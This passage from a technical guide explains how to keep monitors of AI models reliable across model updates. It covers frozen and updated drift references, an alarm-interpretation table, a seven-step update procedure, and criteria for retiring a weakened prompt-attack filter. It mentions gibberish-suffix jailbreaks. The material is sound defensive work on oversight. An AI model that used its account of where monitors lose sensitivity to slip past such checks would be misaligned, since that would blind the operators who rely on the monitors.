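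The simulations measure accuracy against labels, so they apply most directly to a monitor's own detection rate. Most of them also assume that the patient population stays the same. When Feng and colleagues let conditions change so that different versions were best at different times, testing against all versions gave an average sensitivity of 0.69, slightly below the 0.71 from never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) criticizes earlier approval rules for a similar assumption, since their guarantees hold only if the data come from one unchanging source.

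### Keeping a frozen reference beside the updated one

Engineers who monitor data streams face the same choice between a fixed baseline and one that moves. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a study of drift in large data systems, uses both, comparing one stream with the period just before and the other with a static set from before any drift. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that short comparison windows are better at catching sudden changes but may miss gradual ones. A recent snapshot used as the reference may also miss gradual changes.

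*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) also lists recurring drift, in which an old distribution returns, alongside abrupt and gradual drift. If a provider withdraws an update and restores the previous version, a monitor whose reference was taken from the withdrawn version raises an alarm, while a reference frozen before the update shows that the model has returned to its earlier distribution.

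With both references in place, the combination of results is more informative than either alone.

| Updated reference | Frozen reference | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Quiet | No change large enough to detect |
| Alarm | Quiet | A return to earlier behaviour, or a change that offsets an earlier one |
| Quiet | Alarm | Accumulated change from accepted updates |
| Alarm | Alarm | A large new change |

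After several legitimate updates, comparing each response with the frozen model would trigger an alarm on nearly every one, and operators would soon ignore the alarms. The comparison works better as a limit on total change that someone checks once per update. When the model crosses the limit, a person examines how its behaviour differs from the frozen version's. If all the changes are acceptable, the operator can approve a higher limit or freeze a new version, and should record the decision and keep the old reference. Replacing the reference automatically would make it a moving reference that updates less often.

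The second reference roughly doubles the compute needed for scoring, unless the operator scores only a sample of responses. If both references run as alarms, their false positives add up, so an operator who tolerates a total false positive rate of 1% could allow 0.5% for each. The frozen reference should be a model whose weights the operator holds, since a provider can shut down a hosted one.

### A procedure for one update

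1. **Save the old state.** Before the update, store the deployed model or its adapter, the tokenizer, the sampling settings, the threshold, and the scores and responses for a set of labelled cases.
2. **Measure the damage.** Leave the monitor unchanged and run the labelled cases as described in the previous section. Compare the false positive and detection rates with the best earlier version's as well as the last one's.
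3. **Check the total change.** Compare the updated model with the frozen reference. If it exceeds the limit, someone should find out what changed before anybody resets anything.
4. **Try a new threshold.** Set it on about 10,000 recent harmless cases, after labelling the 50 or so with the highest scores. If the detection rate on known attacks is back to its earlier level, the repair is complete.
5. **Repair the reference if separation is still too low.** For a KL alarm, use a snapshot of the accepted version. For a membership test, use the version from just before the training in question. For a detector of machine text, collect 2,000 to 5,000 outputs of the new version and compare a retrained reference, a retrieval store and the old reference.
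6. **Test the result on fresh cases.** The cases used to choose among references or thresholds will make the winner look better than it is, so keep a separate set of harmless and harmful cases for this test.
7. **Run the old and new monitors side by side for a time.** Inspect the cases on which they disagree, then record the new threshold and the model version to which it belongs.

Some models are updated too often for anyone to complete these steps each time. A coding model that its owner updates every five hours needs automatic checks on each version and a full review either on a schedule or whenever the total change reaches its limit.

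Before the update, the operator should set the minimum performance below which they will retire a monitor. Suppose they require a prompt filter to catch at least 20% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. If the filter catches only 27 of 300 fresh attacks (9%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 13%) after every repair has been tried, it has clearly failed the requirement.

The effect on the people who review alarms depends on how rare attacks are. If 100 of 100,000 prompts are attacks, a filter that catches 37% of them produces about 28 alarms for every attack it finds. If it catches only 9%, it produces about 112 alarms for every attack it finds and misses 91 attacks. Before switching the filter off, the operator should check whether it still catches one kind of attack that other safeguards miss, such as gibberish suffixes, and could keep it for that purpose alone. Otherwise the operator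 should switch it off and remove it from the dashboard, because colleagues may take the lack of alarms as a sign that there are no attacks.
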